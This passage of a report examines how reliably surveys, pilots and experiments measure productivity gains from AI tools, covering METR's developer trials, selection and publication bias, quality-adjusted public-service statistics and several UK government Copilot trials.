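Comparisons with computer records show a weak link rather than a consistent bias. At the Norwegian agency, the correlation between how much more productive people felt and the change in how often they submitted code was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 25 people, the true link could be absent or fairly strong, and code submissions are a crude measure of a programmer's work. Butler et al. (2024) surveyed developers before and after three weeks with Copilot and also logged their activity. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, reports that the developers came to find Copilot more useful and enjoyable, but their logged coding time and code submissions did not change significantly. Three weeks may have been too short for a change to appear.

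Much more evidence exists on how accurately people report their use of phones and social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies with both self-reports and device logs and found a correlation of 0.38 between the two. Only 3 of 49 comparisons had an average self-report within 5 per cent of the logged figure. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low. Poor memory for time therefore doesn't push estimates in one direction. If AI surveys overestimate time saved, the likelier reasons are specific to AI, such as what people expect of it or how easy it makes the work feel.

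### METR's 2026 survey

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about newer AI tools. Their median estimates were a speed uplift of 3 times and a value uplift of 1.4 to 2 times. The survey asked three separate questions about value.

METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. It also says they may have overcorrected, or their work may differ from other people's.

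METR then examined the seven people who had claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more described feats that METR doubted AI agents could manage. Another did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had raised the quantity of work more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the last two. A few exaggerated answers hardly move a median but can move an average a good deal, so it matters which one a publisher reports.

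When asked the same question about three dates, the median respondent put value uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure agrees with the forecast that developers in METR's trial made at about that time, but those developers turned out to be slower with AI. Agreement between surveys is therefore weak evidence that their estimates are right, because respondents may share the same mistake.

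METR tried to check workers' answers by asking how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median respondent said 29 per cent of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because most of the benefit of an employee's AI use goes to the employer. The response rate was also only about 2 per cent, and people who finish a long questionnaire about AI may have unusual views on it.

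### Executives, staff and the cost of checking

Senior people report larger savings than their staff. Section, an AI consulting firm, surveyed 5,000 white-collar workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada in autumn 2025. More than 40 per cent of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of non-managers said it saved them less than two, according to the news site OODA Loop. Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026) found a narrower gap, with 60 per cent of leaders, 52 per cent of managers and 42 per cent of frontline employees reporting that they saved at least eight hours. Both firms sell advice on AI, so they have an interest in finding such a gap.

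The surveys disagree more about frontline staff than about their bosses. In one, 42 per cent of frontline staff report saving a full day a week, while in the other most report saving almost nothing. BCG's figures cover people who use AI regularly, and the tools improved between the two surveys, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

An academic survey of more than 6,000 executives in four countries, reported by Fortune (2026), gives grounds for doubting executives' higher estimates. Nearly 70 per cent used AI for less than an hour a week, including 28 per cent who never used it, and only 7 per cent used it for more than five hours. If Section's executives were similar, most of those claiming to save eight hours must have done so with five hours of use or less. That is possible, since one request can replace an afternoon of research, but it would have to happen nearly every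 week. Executives in the United States used AI for 1.7 hours a week on average, about the same as American employees, so heavier use doesn't explain why they report saving more. They might still gain more, because much of their work is reading and drafting, which chatbots do well, and they may pass the output to somebody else to check.

Workers asked how many hours they save must also decide for themselves whether to subtract the time they spend on prompting, checking and correcting. In the survey by the software vendor Glean, subtracting that time reduced the headline saving from twelve hours a week to fewer than six. An estimate that leaves it in will always be too high, and by a lot if the tool often makes mistakes.

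Subtracting checking time makes people who don't check appear to save the most. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six. In a survey, the first would report saving 56 minutes and the second 84. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts written by AI. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. It let none through when it knew the true error rate. People may not behave like an AI reviewer, but an employee who overrates the tool has the same reason to check less.

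### What makes a survey worth having

Surveys remain useful because trials are slow and increasingly hard to run, now that many developers refuse to do half their work without AI. A company can survey its whole staff in a week and repeat the survey every quarter. Surveys can also collect information that only workers can provide, such as which tasks they no longer dread.

Staff are also better at judging where AI helps than how much it helps. In METR's trial, AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. Such estimates can help a manager decide which teams should get a tool first, even if every percentage is wrong.

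The simplest improvement is to ask people to record their time instead of estimating savings. Developers in the trial logged their hours almost as accurately as a screen recorder and misjudged only how their times with and without AI compared. An employer could have staff log the total time for particular tasks, including prompting and corrections, and compare it with similar tasks done without AI. METR hopes to combine questionnaires with time-use studies for a similar reason. If only an estimate is available, a question about one task finished that day should be easier to answer than one about the past month. The answer options should include "it took longer".

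AI companies tend to poll their own technical staff, as Anthropic did. METR advises them to ask managers or productivity researchers instead, who may be less biased about gains that aren't their own. The results from executives suggest a limit to this advice, since a manager who chose the tool or has to defend its budget is hardly neutral. It would be better to ask someone who sees the finished work and had no part in buying the software.

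It also helps to survey the same people each time. METR wants to return to its participants, partly to compare the gains they forecast with the gains they later report. It also wants a shorter questionnaire, because many people complained of fatigue. It scored each response for contradictions, such as shares of working time that added up to far more than 100 per cent, and discarded 10 of the 359 responses. A company that publishes a survey figure should be able to say how it checked its responses and how many it discarded, and to show what it found when it compared a few of the largest claims with the work itself.

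## Who and what the figure leaves out

An organisation could time every task accurately and still publish a misleading figure, because people and tasks drop out at each stage between buying a tool and announcing a result. Managers decide which teams get the tool. Some staff volunteer, some of those give up, only part of the remainder answer the survey, and somebody then decides whether the result is worth publishing. In company and government pilots, these losses usually make the gain look bigger than it would be across the whole organisation. Experiments that ask people to do some of their work without AI have recently understated the gain, because the people and tasks that gain most tend to stay out.

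### Teams and volunteers

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot licences to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. It gave them only to central office staff, first come, first served, often after a nomination by a manager or colleague (DWP, 2026). Jobcentre staff, who deal with claimants, got none. People used Copilot mainly for meetings, emails and documents, so the average gain among central office staff is probably too high for the department as a whole.

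Publicity tends to leave out this kind of limit. After the cross-government trial, Microsoft wrote that the saving of 26 minutes a day would bring a significant boost "when scaled across the public workforce". That workforce includes nurses and prison officers. Microsoft also described Jobcentre work coaches using Copilot to personalise advice. They may have had the free version, which reached all DWP staff in April 2025 and which DWP's evaluation didn't cover.

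Volunteers can differ from their colleagues even within one office. Suppose 200 of an organisation's 1,000 staff volunteer for a pilot and save 50 minutes a day each. The other 800 would save 10 minutes each if they had the tool.

pilot average: 50 minutes

whole organisation: (0.2 × 50) + (0.8 × 10) = 18 minutes

A finance director who budgets for 50 minutes will expect nearly three times what the organisation gets. That figure is correct for deciding whether the volunteers should keep their licences, but the correct figure for deciding whether to buy 800 more is 10 minutes, which is lower than either average.

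Early adopters may also have learned skills that the rest of the staff lack. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) is a case study of a plug-in for coding assistants, and 85 per cent of the engineers who answered its survey were already using AI every day. The study warns that newcomers would face a different and more complex adjustment, so its estimate of time saved is a poor guide to how much time they would save.

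Relying on volunteers doesn't always push the figure up, however. DWP surveyed people with and without Copilot and compared how long they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails. Copilot users spent 10 minutes less. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health changed this by two minutes at most, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19. DWP suggests that people who are keen on technology may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example by refining their emails, so comparing them with less keen colleagues hid part of the saving. DWP admits that this adjustment is imperfect because it asked people how interested they had been only after they had used the tool, which may have changed their answers. It also says that volunteers' enthusiasm could have inflated the benefits. The 19 minutes is an average over the eight tasks rather than a total, so it isn't comparable with the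 26 minutes from the cross-government trial.

Differences in skill could also make the volunteers' average gain lower than that of the whole workforce. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) reviews 45 studies. Of the 26 that looked at who gained most from AI, 16 found that less skilled or less experienced workers did. If a pilot attracts an organisation's strongest staff, those who don't take part might gain more than those who do.

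### People who give up or don't answer

In the UK's cross-government trial, the Government Digital Service gave out 20,000 licences, and 7,115 holders answered the survey that produced the 26 minutes. Only 2 per cent of respondents said they had not used Copilot at all, but Microsoft's usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two figures measure different things, since someone can try a tool in October and abandon it by November, but the gap suggests that people who stopped using Copilot were less likely to reply. That would make the average too high for licence holders as a group.

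Fewer people answered each successive survey in the Australian government's Copilot trial. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* lists 1,556 respondents before they used the tool, 1,159 partway through and 831 at the end. Some of those missing may have stopped using Copilot, and others may have tired of surveys. Only the loss of the first group would raise the average reported gain, and the totals don't show how many people were in each.

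Those who did answer were unusually senior. The agency's *Methodological limitations* shows that the top three grades make up about 32 per cent of Australian public servants but about 62 per cent of respondents to the first survey. In some company surveys, senior staff report larger savings than their juniors. If that was also true here, the average would be too high. In the UK trial, though, savings were similar across most grades, so the imbalance may have mattered little.

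Users who like the tool also have a reason to reply to a survey about it. DWP surveyed users in February, before their licences were due to expire at the end of March, and 77 per cent said they were extremely interested in an extension. DWP accepts that some may have answered favourably because they wanted to keep the tool.

### Changes in headcount

Output per person can change because the makeup of the team changes. Suppose eight experienced members of a team finish 10 jobs a week each and two new recruits finish 2 each. The average is 8.4. If the firm lets the recruits go, the average rises by 19 per cent to 10, while the team's total falls from 84 jobs to 80. If this happens in the year the firm adopts AI, the rise will look like an effect of the tool in a before-and-after comparison. If the firm instead hires many beginners that year, the comparison will understate the gain from the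 tool.

Averaging over everyone who contributes can also hide a gain. Suppose 100 engineers each add 10 changes a week to a company's code, and AI then enables 50 designers to add one each. Total output rises by 5 per cent, but the average per contributor falls from 10 to 7. Anthropic's count of code per contributor has this weakness. A reader can avoid both errors by asking for the total as well as the average, and for the change among people who contributed throughout the period.

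### METR's late-2025 experiment

Randomised experiments on people who already use AI tend to lose those who don't want to give it up. Becker and colleagues warned of this in an appendix on METR's early-2025 trial, although no developer raised it during recruitment. It became a serious problem in METR's next experiment.

METR (2026) began this second experiment in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Altogether, the developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, where software projects' files are stored. As before, METR used a coin toss to decide which tasks they could do with AI.

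| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means the work took less time. Both late-2025 ranges include zero. The first two rows also cover different people, since six of the original developers are missing from the second.

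Some people posted online that METR had found an 18 per cent productivity boost. In the blog post *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) pointed out that METR had not said this. The 18 per cent is a reduction in the time ten people took, and METR regards the data as very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up.

METR's main concern was that developers were keeping their best uses of AI out of its randomised trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed the most optimistic. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The share of tasks they held back is unknown.

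For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, 70 of them take 0.9 hours and the other 30 take 0.2 hours.

all 100 tasks: (70 × 0.9) + (30 × 0.2) = 69 hours, a saving of 31%

Now suppose she holds back half of the 30, because she can't face doing them by hand. The experiment then covers 85 tasks.

85 tasks: (70 × 0.9) + (15 × 0.2) = 66 hours, a saving of 22%

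The randomisation works perfectly on the tasks she submits, but the measured saving is still too small because it excludes the tasks she holds back. If she held back all 30, the measured saving would be 10 per cent, and the data would not show what was missing. One developer in METR's experiment admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

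Other problems probably biased the figure in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks were quicker, which made working without AI look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. METR thinks the pay cut added to the selection effect, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

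For these reasons METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound, meaning the true saving is probably at least as large. It adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. Other flaws could make the estimate too high or too low, such as the trouble developers had logging their time while running several AI agents at once. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how much documentation they wrote.

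The argument also depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up most. They seem to have some idea, since their forecasts in the early-2025 trial ranked the tasks in roughly the right order. The pseudonymous blogger TFD found something similar in the newer data (*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, 2026). AI cut time by 6 per cent across the whole sample, by 12 per cent on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5 per cent on the rest. TFD tried more than one way of dividing the tasks, chose one that produced a large difference, and didn't calculate margins of error, so the true gap could be smaller.

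TFD also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and the largest was a 25 per cent saving. To see how far selection might have distorted the average, TFD assumed that half the sample was missing and that the missing half resembled the people and tasks that gained most. Under these assumptions, the average saving was about 20 per cent. TFD says that this is not a correction, since nobody measured the missing tasks, and that the assumptions deliberately favour a large effect.

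The omission of tasks that suit AI may not be enough to explain the gap between measured and claimed gains. A task that takes 2 hours instead of 20 is a 90 per cent saving, well outside anything TFD could infer from the developers' averages, but such tasks would have to be common to change the overall picture. If they made up a fifth of all working hours, and AI saved 6 per cent on everything else, the total saving would be 23 per cent, and people would work about 1.3 times as fast. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey typically claimed 3 times, so on these assumptions selection alone doesn't explain the gap. But they were using newer tools, and many were describing work they would not have done without AI, so the two figures could both be roughly right.

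### Which results reach the public

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI pilots organisations run and how many they report. The nearest evidence comes from trials of government "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that are meant to encourage people to take up a service. In *RCTs to scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared trials published in academic journals with a set of 126 trials covering over 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. They found that the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 in the set of 126. Only 16 of the 126 had appeared as academic papers.

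They estimate that selective publication explains about 70 per cent of the gap. Small trials made the gap worse, because their results vary widely by chance and the results that happen to be large get published. Differences in the kind of nudge account for most of the rest. There is no reason to expect the same sixfold exaggeration with AI, but selective publication requires only that people prefer to publish good results, and a company that tests software in private has no duty to publish the bad ones.

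An organisation that runs enough pilots can get a successful one by chance. Suppose a tool has no effect, and random variation moves each pilot's result by around 10 per cent in either direction (one standard deviation). The best of ten pilots will then show a gain of about 15 per cent on average. If the organisation publishes only that pilot, it will report a gain that is due to chance, even though every number in the report is accurate.

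Some research on AI and productivity shows signs of the same problem, though the evidence is mixed. Of the 45 studies that Coupé and Wu reviewed, 31 reported a positive effect in their summaries, 12 a mixed one and 2 none. The 20 studies that gave a percentage in their summaries reported an average gain of about 33 per cent, while the median of all 1,161 estimates in the studies was under 15 per cent. The two figures cover different sets of studies, but they suggest that people who read only the summaries will overestimate the gain.

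Coupé and Wu's preferred average, which gives more weight to precise estimates, was a gain of 16.7 per cent. They then checked whether less precise studies tended to report bigger effects, as they would if researchers didn't publish small studies with disappointing results. One standard correction, which estimates what a study with no sampling error would find, lowered the average to 7.4 per cent. Another, which assumes that the bias is concentrated in the least precise studies, left it at 16.7 per cent. Coupé and Wu prefer the second and conclude that publication bias is not a major factor. A cautious reader could treat 7 to 17 per cent as the range, bearing in mind that the studies are from May 2025 or earlier.

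*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, a unit based on how much programmers' results normally vary. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, though the company and open-source effects could be zero. Studies with a lower risk of bias found an effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

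Here too the results were lopsided in the way that missing studies would produce. But when Maier and colleagues estimated how many studies were missing, the estimate was zero. They suggest that the lopsidedness may reflect real differences between settings. Laboratory tasks are short and tidy, and programmers there don't have to understand an old codebase or wait for a colleague's approval. Whether studies are missing or settings differ, someone who applies a laboratory figure to a company will probably overestimate the gain.

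*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI in software development, suggests that positive results may be more likely to appear when a vendor runs the study. It treats METR's early-2025 finding of a slowdown as notable partly because negative results are so rare in this literature. Rarity can also make a result famous, so newspaper readers may read more about one slowdown than about a dozen modest gains.

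Companies that adopt AI also select what they say about it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis used an AI model to sort what executives said about productivity on about 490,000 earnings calls between 2000 and 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reports that about 95 per cent of the sentences linking AI to productivity described gains that executives expected. When executives did describe AI's effect, 95 per cent said productivity was rising, compared with 75 per cent when they discussed productivity without mentioning AI.

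One of the economists, Aakash Kalyani, answers that the optimism is more than talk, because firms that speak well of AI have also raised their investment and research spending. That is good evidence that executives believe what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right. Some of the largest spenders are also technology firms that build AI infrastructure and profit when other companies buy AI.

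### Checks to make from published material

The most informative comparison is between people who were randomly chosen to receive the tool and people who asked for it. If both groups gain about the same, volunteering probably made little difference. The number of randomly chosen users who replied matters as much as the number who got a licence. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes a trial in which about 30 per cent of licences went to randomly chosen staff, but 82 per cent of the diaries returned came from volunteers.

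A reader should also look for a number at each stage: people eligible, people offered the tool, people still using it at the end and people who answered the survey. With these, anyone can work out a figure per person. In the cross-government trial, the 26 minutes is an average over respondents, nearly all of whom had used Copilot. If every active licence holder saved as much as they did, and the inactive fifth saved nothing, the average per licence is about 21 minutes. If nobody outside the survey saved anything, it is:

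26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000 = 9 minutes

Nine minutes a day is surely too low, because plenty of people who use a tool ignore questionnaires about it. But a department can test its business case against that figure. If the licences would pay for themselves at nine minutes, the missing answers don't matter much. If they would pay for themselves only at 26, the department needs to find out what the other 12,885 people did.

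The same calculation gives a first estimate for a whole organisation if the reader divides by everyone eligible instead of everyone with a licence. This counts people without the tool as saving nothing, which is right for the pilot but too pessimistic for a full rollout. In the earlier example, the pilot saved 10 minutes per member of staff, and a full rollout would save 18. Nobody can know the full-rollout figure without a random group, so a publisher who quotes one without it has assumed how the rest of the staff would behave.

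Readers can judge an experiment better if they know how many tasks participants finished with AI and how many without. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks similar at the start, so if participants finished far fewer tasks without AI, they abandoned some of those tasks, and the result probably understates the gain. METR learned that developers had withheld tasks only because it asked them, so an experiment on current AI users that doesn't report asking participants about this has probably missed some withheld tasks. Readers of a company's success story need to know how many other pilots the company ran, and whether it chose which one to publish before or after it saw the results.

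## Quality, and how public-service statistics account for it

A productivity figure can cover the right people and tasks and still mislead if AI has made the work better or worse. A shop learns about a drop in quality when customers buy less or refuse to pay the old price. Nobody buys a benefits decision or an internal briefing, so there are no sales or prices to show a drop in quality. Someone has to assess the quality of the work separately from counting it.

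Government statisticians have struggled with this for decades. Public services make up around a fifth of the UK's gross domestic product (GDP), according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (March 2025). Their method also suits most internal office work, which, like public services, has no price.

### When output equals spending

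National accounts used to set the output of government equal to its inputs. If a government employed 5 per cent more teachers, the accounts recorded 5 per cent more education. As ab Iorwerth (2006) points out in *How to Measure Government Productivity*, this imposed zero productivity growth on the whole government sector. A school's measured productivity would have stayed the same whether it taught twice as many pupils with the same staff or doubled its staff to teach the same pupils. Firms that offer their AI spending as proof of AI's benefits are also using an input to measure output.

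In 1998 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) began to measure public-service output with direct counts, such as the number of pupils instead of the number of teachers. But if a school hires more teachers to make its classes smaller, the number of pupils stays the same and measured productivity falls, even if the pupils learn more.

In 2003 the National Statistician, Len Cook, asked Sir Tony Atkinson to review how government output was measured. Atkinson (2005), in *The Atkinson review*, recommended measuring it, as far as possible, in much the same way as the output of private firms. He said statisticians should adjust output for quality, but only for the part of any improvement that the service itself had caused. He also recommended that they count all inputs, including buildings and equipment, and look for independent evidence that the results were plausible. The ONS's *Progress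 in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (2009) estimated that the resulting changes had added 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of government output between 1995 and 2005.

### The method in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office decides 100 simple renewals and 10 complicated appeals a week. After it introduces an AI tool, it decides 130 renewals and 9 appeals.

The office first counts its finished work. The total rises from 110 cases to 139, a gain of 26 per cent.

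An appeal takes much more work than a renewal, so the office then weights each type by what one cost to produce before the change. If a renewal cost £20 and an appeal cost £200:

before: (100 × £20) + (10 × £200) = £4,000

after: (130 × £20) + (9 × £200) = £4,400

Output weighted by cost has risen by 10 per cent. The weights remove most of the apparent gain from handling more easy cases. The comparison uses the old costs, so a renewal doesn't count for less just because AI has made it cheaper. Cost substitutes for a market price, which these services lack, on the assumption that a government wouldn't spend ten times as much on an appeal as on a renewal unless it was worth roughly ten times as much. That assumption is often doubtful, but it is easier to defend than treating all cases as equal.

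The next step is to adjust for quality. To keep the sums simple, suppose the office makes only one kind of decision. With AI it goes from 100 decisions a week to 110, but the share that are wrong rises from 4 to 8 per cent. It now makes 5.2 more right decisions a week and 4.8 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong decision does:

| Effect of one wrong decision | Output before | Output after | Change |
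|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing, but harmless | 96 | 101.2 | +5.4% |
| Cancels one right decision | 92 | 92.4 | +0.4% |
| Cancels two right decisions | 88 | 83.6 | −5.0% |

The 10 per cent gain almost disappears if each wrong decision cancels out a right one, and becomes a loss if wrong decisions do slightly more harm than right ones do good. The office would ideally weight errors by the harm they cause, since a claimant wrongly refused may go without money for months, while a small overpayment may do little damage.

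A simple count can also miss a gain in quality. If the office still makes 100 decisions a week but cuts its error rate from 8 to 4 per cent, the middle row's rule gives a 9.5 per cent improvement and a simple count gives none.

The office can estimate its error rate by having experienced staff re-decide a random sample of cases, without knowing which ones involved AI. The sample has to be fairly large. With 200 cases from each period, the margin of error on the difference between 4 and 8 per cent would be about 4.6 percentage points, so chance could explain the whole difference. With 600 from each, the margin would be about 2.7 points.

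The office then divides output by inputs. If staff hours stay the same but licences and training raise the total cost of running the office by 2 per cent, the 0.4 per cent gain in output becomes a fall in productivity of about 1.5 per cent.

Last, it checks the answer against evidence not used in the calculation. If output has risen by 10 per cent and claims have not increased, the backlog should be shrinking. If the decisions are as good as before, appeal tribunals shouldn't be overturning a larger share of them.

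### Disputes over health and education

Statisticians have argued for twenty years about how to make these adjustments in hospitals and schools, where they are harder than in an invented office. *Measurement of UK government output and productivity for the national accounts* (Atkinson, 2005) made specific proposals for health, education, public order and social protection.

Statisticians measure hospital output by counting treatments and weighting them by cost. *Developing new approaches to measuring NHS outputs and productivity*, by a research team working alongside Atkinson, proposed adjusting the count for patients' survival, the improvement in their health and the time they waited. In the simplest version, if 1,000 patients have an operation each year and the number who survive rises from 960 to 970, measured output rises by about 1 per cent.

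But survival may rise without any improvement in the operation, because patients were healthier to begin with or surgeons turned away the riskiest cases. Survival is also a poor measure of the quality of a hip replacement, which people have to reduce pain and walk again.

The choice of quality adjustment can decide whether measured productivity rises or falls. In 2006 the ONS published several estimates of productivity in the National Health Service (NHS) between 1995 and 2004, all based on the same treatments. Without any quality adjustment, productivity fell by about 1 per cent a year. With adjustments for factors such as survival and waiting times, it was roughly flat. When the statisticians also assumed that good health becomes more valuable as a country grows richer, it rose by about 1 per cent a year. Readers of a quality-adjusted AI productivity figure should therefore ask for the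 unadjusted figure too.

For schools, the ONS used to count pupils and add a fixed 0.25 per cent a year for improving quality. After the review, it used results in GCSEs, the exams most pupils in England take at sixteen, to measure quality. Critics objected that grades can rise because exams get easier or because schools steer pupils towards subjects that earn more points. Results at sixteen also reflect eleven years of teaching and a good deal of help from home, so they are a poor measure of how well schools performed in a single year.

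The pandemic made the weakness of using grades to measure quality obvious. In 2019 about 21 per cent of GCSE entries in the UK received one of the top grades. In 2021, when teachers awarded the grades because exams were cancelled, 29 per cent did. An index based on those grades would have shown schools improving quickly during a period when many were closed to most pupils for weeks.

AI creates a similar risk wherever people grade their own work, or where quality is measured by features that AI imitates well. A manager who scores reports on grammar and layout will find that AI has improved them. The reports may be better, but the scores don't measure whether their conclusions are right.

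### Work that moves online or disappears

Cost weights give misleading results when a service moves to a cheaper channel. Suppose an office answers 1,000 enquiries a month by phone, at £8 each, and 1,000 through an online assistant, at £1 each. Then 500 of the phone enquiries move to the assistant.

output before: (1,000 × £8) + (1,000 × £1) = £9,000

output after: (500 × £8) + (1,500 × £1) = £5,500

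Weighted output has fallen by 39 per cent, although 2,000 people still got an answer. Spending has also fallen by 39 per cent, so measured productivity hasn't changed and the statistics show none of the benefit of going online. If the office instead treats a phone answer and an online answer as the same product, output stays at 2,000 answers and productivity rises by 64 per cent.

The right figure depends on whether the online answers are as good as those given by phone. If a third of the people who use the assistant give up and ring anyway, the office counts them twice even though it has helped them only once. The ONS faced a similar question when schools taught pupils at home during the pandemic. It gave those pupils less weight because they were getting through less material than they would have in class.

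Work that is no longer needed is even harder to account for. A correct first decision prevents an appeal, and a clearer letter reduces phone calls. If an office counts appeals and calls as output, its measured output falls when the service improves. The best available remedy is to count the people whose problems the office has solved, if it can find that out.

In the 2025 review, which the Chancellor had requested two years earlier, the UK Statistics Authority recommended keeping Atkinson's principles as the basis of the statistics, but accepted that cost is sometimes a weaker weight than the alternatives. Statisticians may now use another weight where they can make a clear case that it better reflects the value of the service. In the example above, they could give phone and online answers the same weight if people valued them equally.

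The review also prepared the UK's figures for the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, which allows quality adjustments to the output of public services. Its results challenge the old idea, known as Baumol's cost disease, that services relying on people's time can hardly become more productive. Some parts of government remain very hard to measure, such as defence, one of the ten service areas listed by Watson, Hoskins and Ortega-Argilés in *Public Sector Productivity*. Nobody has found a good way to count units of defence. Heys and Prestwood, who have 45 years at the ONS between them, write in *Public services productivity* (2025) that measuring public services remained a challenge for much of that time.

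### Six UK trials

None of the UK government's trials of AI assistants followed this method from start to finish. They mostly asked staff how much time they had saved, and their results are easy to confuse. Resultsense (2025), for example, attributed the cross-government trial's figure of 26 minutes saved a day to the Department for Business and Trade.

Two more trials tested Microsoft's Copilot, in addition to the three already described. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* summarises one at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, and the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* announced the results of the other. A sixth trial gave programmers AI coding assistants, and the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) sets out its scope.

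| Trial | Who had the tool | Headline saving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations | 26 minutes a day | One survey, 7,115 replies |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 staff, about 70% volunteers | No single figure | 300 diaries, 11 observed sessions |
| Work and Pensions | 3,549 central office staff | 19 minutes a day | Surveys of users and non-users |
| HMRC | 3,000 staff chosen at random | About 60 minutes a week | Users' reports, adjusted downwards |
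| NHS | Over 30,000 staff in 90 organisations | 43 minutes a day | Users' reports |
| Coding assistants | 2,500 licences available | 56 minutes a day | Surveys and usage data |

The savings can't be added together, partly because the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions also took part in the cross-government trial. They can't be used to rank the departments either. HMRC's hour a week is 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure, but HMRC picked its users at random and then adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered, so its staff may have gained as much as staff elsewhere.

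The Department for Business and Trade came closest to measuring quality. Its staff recorded in a week-long diary how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The department then asked whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without it. If the answer to either was no, the department counted the time spent as a loss.

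The adjustment changed some results a great deal. The average saving on a data analysis task fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and on a presentation from 0.8 hours to zero. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The adjustment removes an obvious exaggeration, but it may go too far, because it assumes that every task people took on because of Copilot was worthless.

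The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst who didn't know which was which marked the results out of five:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
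| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users wrote better summaries in less than a third of the time. Their slides were quicker to make but much less accurate, and their data analysis was both slower and worse. A diary of time saved would have made the slides look like a success. If a colleague had to redo an inaccurate slide from scratch, the total time would be 29 minutes, compared with 18.5 without Copilot. On those timings, using Copilot for slides saves time only if fewer than about 42 per cent of them need redoing.

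Each average comes from two or three people, so different participants might have reversed any of these results. Still, people reported saving time on data analysis in the diaries but lost time on it in the observed sessions. The department's conclusion that bias had only a small effect on its time savings is therefore hard to accept for that task.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and the colleagues without licences whom it interviewed hadn't noticed any improvement. This finding leaves open whether productivity rose, although commentators have given it a lot of weight. The department says that productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on it.

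The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) asked Copilot users and non-users how satisfied they were with the quality of their own work. Users scored 0.49 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the difference barely changed when DWP adjusted for grade, age, job and interest in AI. But if people feel better about an email because Copilot polished it, these adjustments won't remove that effect, and DWP didn't ask recipients what they thought of the emails.

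Its time figure is odd too. The 19-minute average is based on estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. Together they add up to 155 minutes a day, about a third of a working day. Yet when asked directly, only 30 per cent of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour. People who estimate their time task by task may count the same minutes more than once, or users may have differed from non-users in ways DWP couldn't adjust for.

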